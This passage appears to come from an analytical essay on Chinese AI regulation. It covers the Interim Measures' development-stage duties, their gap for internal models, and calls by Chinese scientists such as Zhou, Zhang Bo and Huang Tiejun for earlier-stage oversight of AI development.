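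Since August 2023, binding rules have required providers to address some harms during development rather than leaving them until the end. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and improve their models, as well as when they offer the service. Article 7 requires them to use lawful sources of training data. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own use.

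This is a gap in a system that some lawyers regard as nearly complete. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) wrote in April, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A full picture of China's AI regulations"), that the system had basically taken shape with the rules on human-like services. The firm says regulators wrote the rules for particular uses of AI, such as recommending content, synthesising voices and images, or imitating a human companion. That approach suits an agency whose main concern is what reaches the public, but it leaves less room for a general duty to make a model safe before anyone has decided what to use it for.

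Zhou's essay is part of a wider discussion among Chinese scientists. Zhang Bo (张钹) of Tsinghua University, another of Logogram's three researchers, also wants attention to the earlier stages and has recommended supervising the whole process of AI research, development and use. At the 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, he warned that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for investment in dealing with risks to match the enthusiasm for development, though he doubted this would happen.

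Zhou's own contributions are mainly the 45-degree standard, the Causal Ladder and the criticism that companies still work in the wrong order. Balancing development with *anquan* was already policy, and voluntary guidance already advised dealing with risks during development. The criticism is the most interesting part for someone reading the regulator's magazine. Zhou made it eight or nine months after Framework 2.0 and described the problem as unsolved, which suggests he didn't think voluntary guidance had changed what companies do. He blamed the companies and not the CAC, at least in the part that Trivium reports. But if he is right, stricter requirements for developers would be an obvious next step, and it would be worth checking later versions of the Framework and any new draft rules for his wording.
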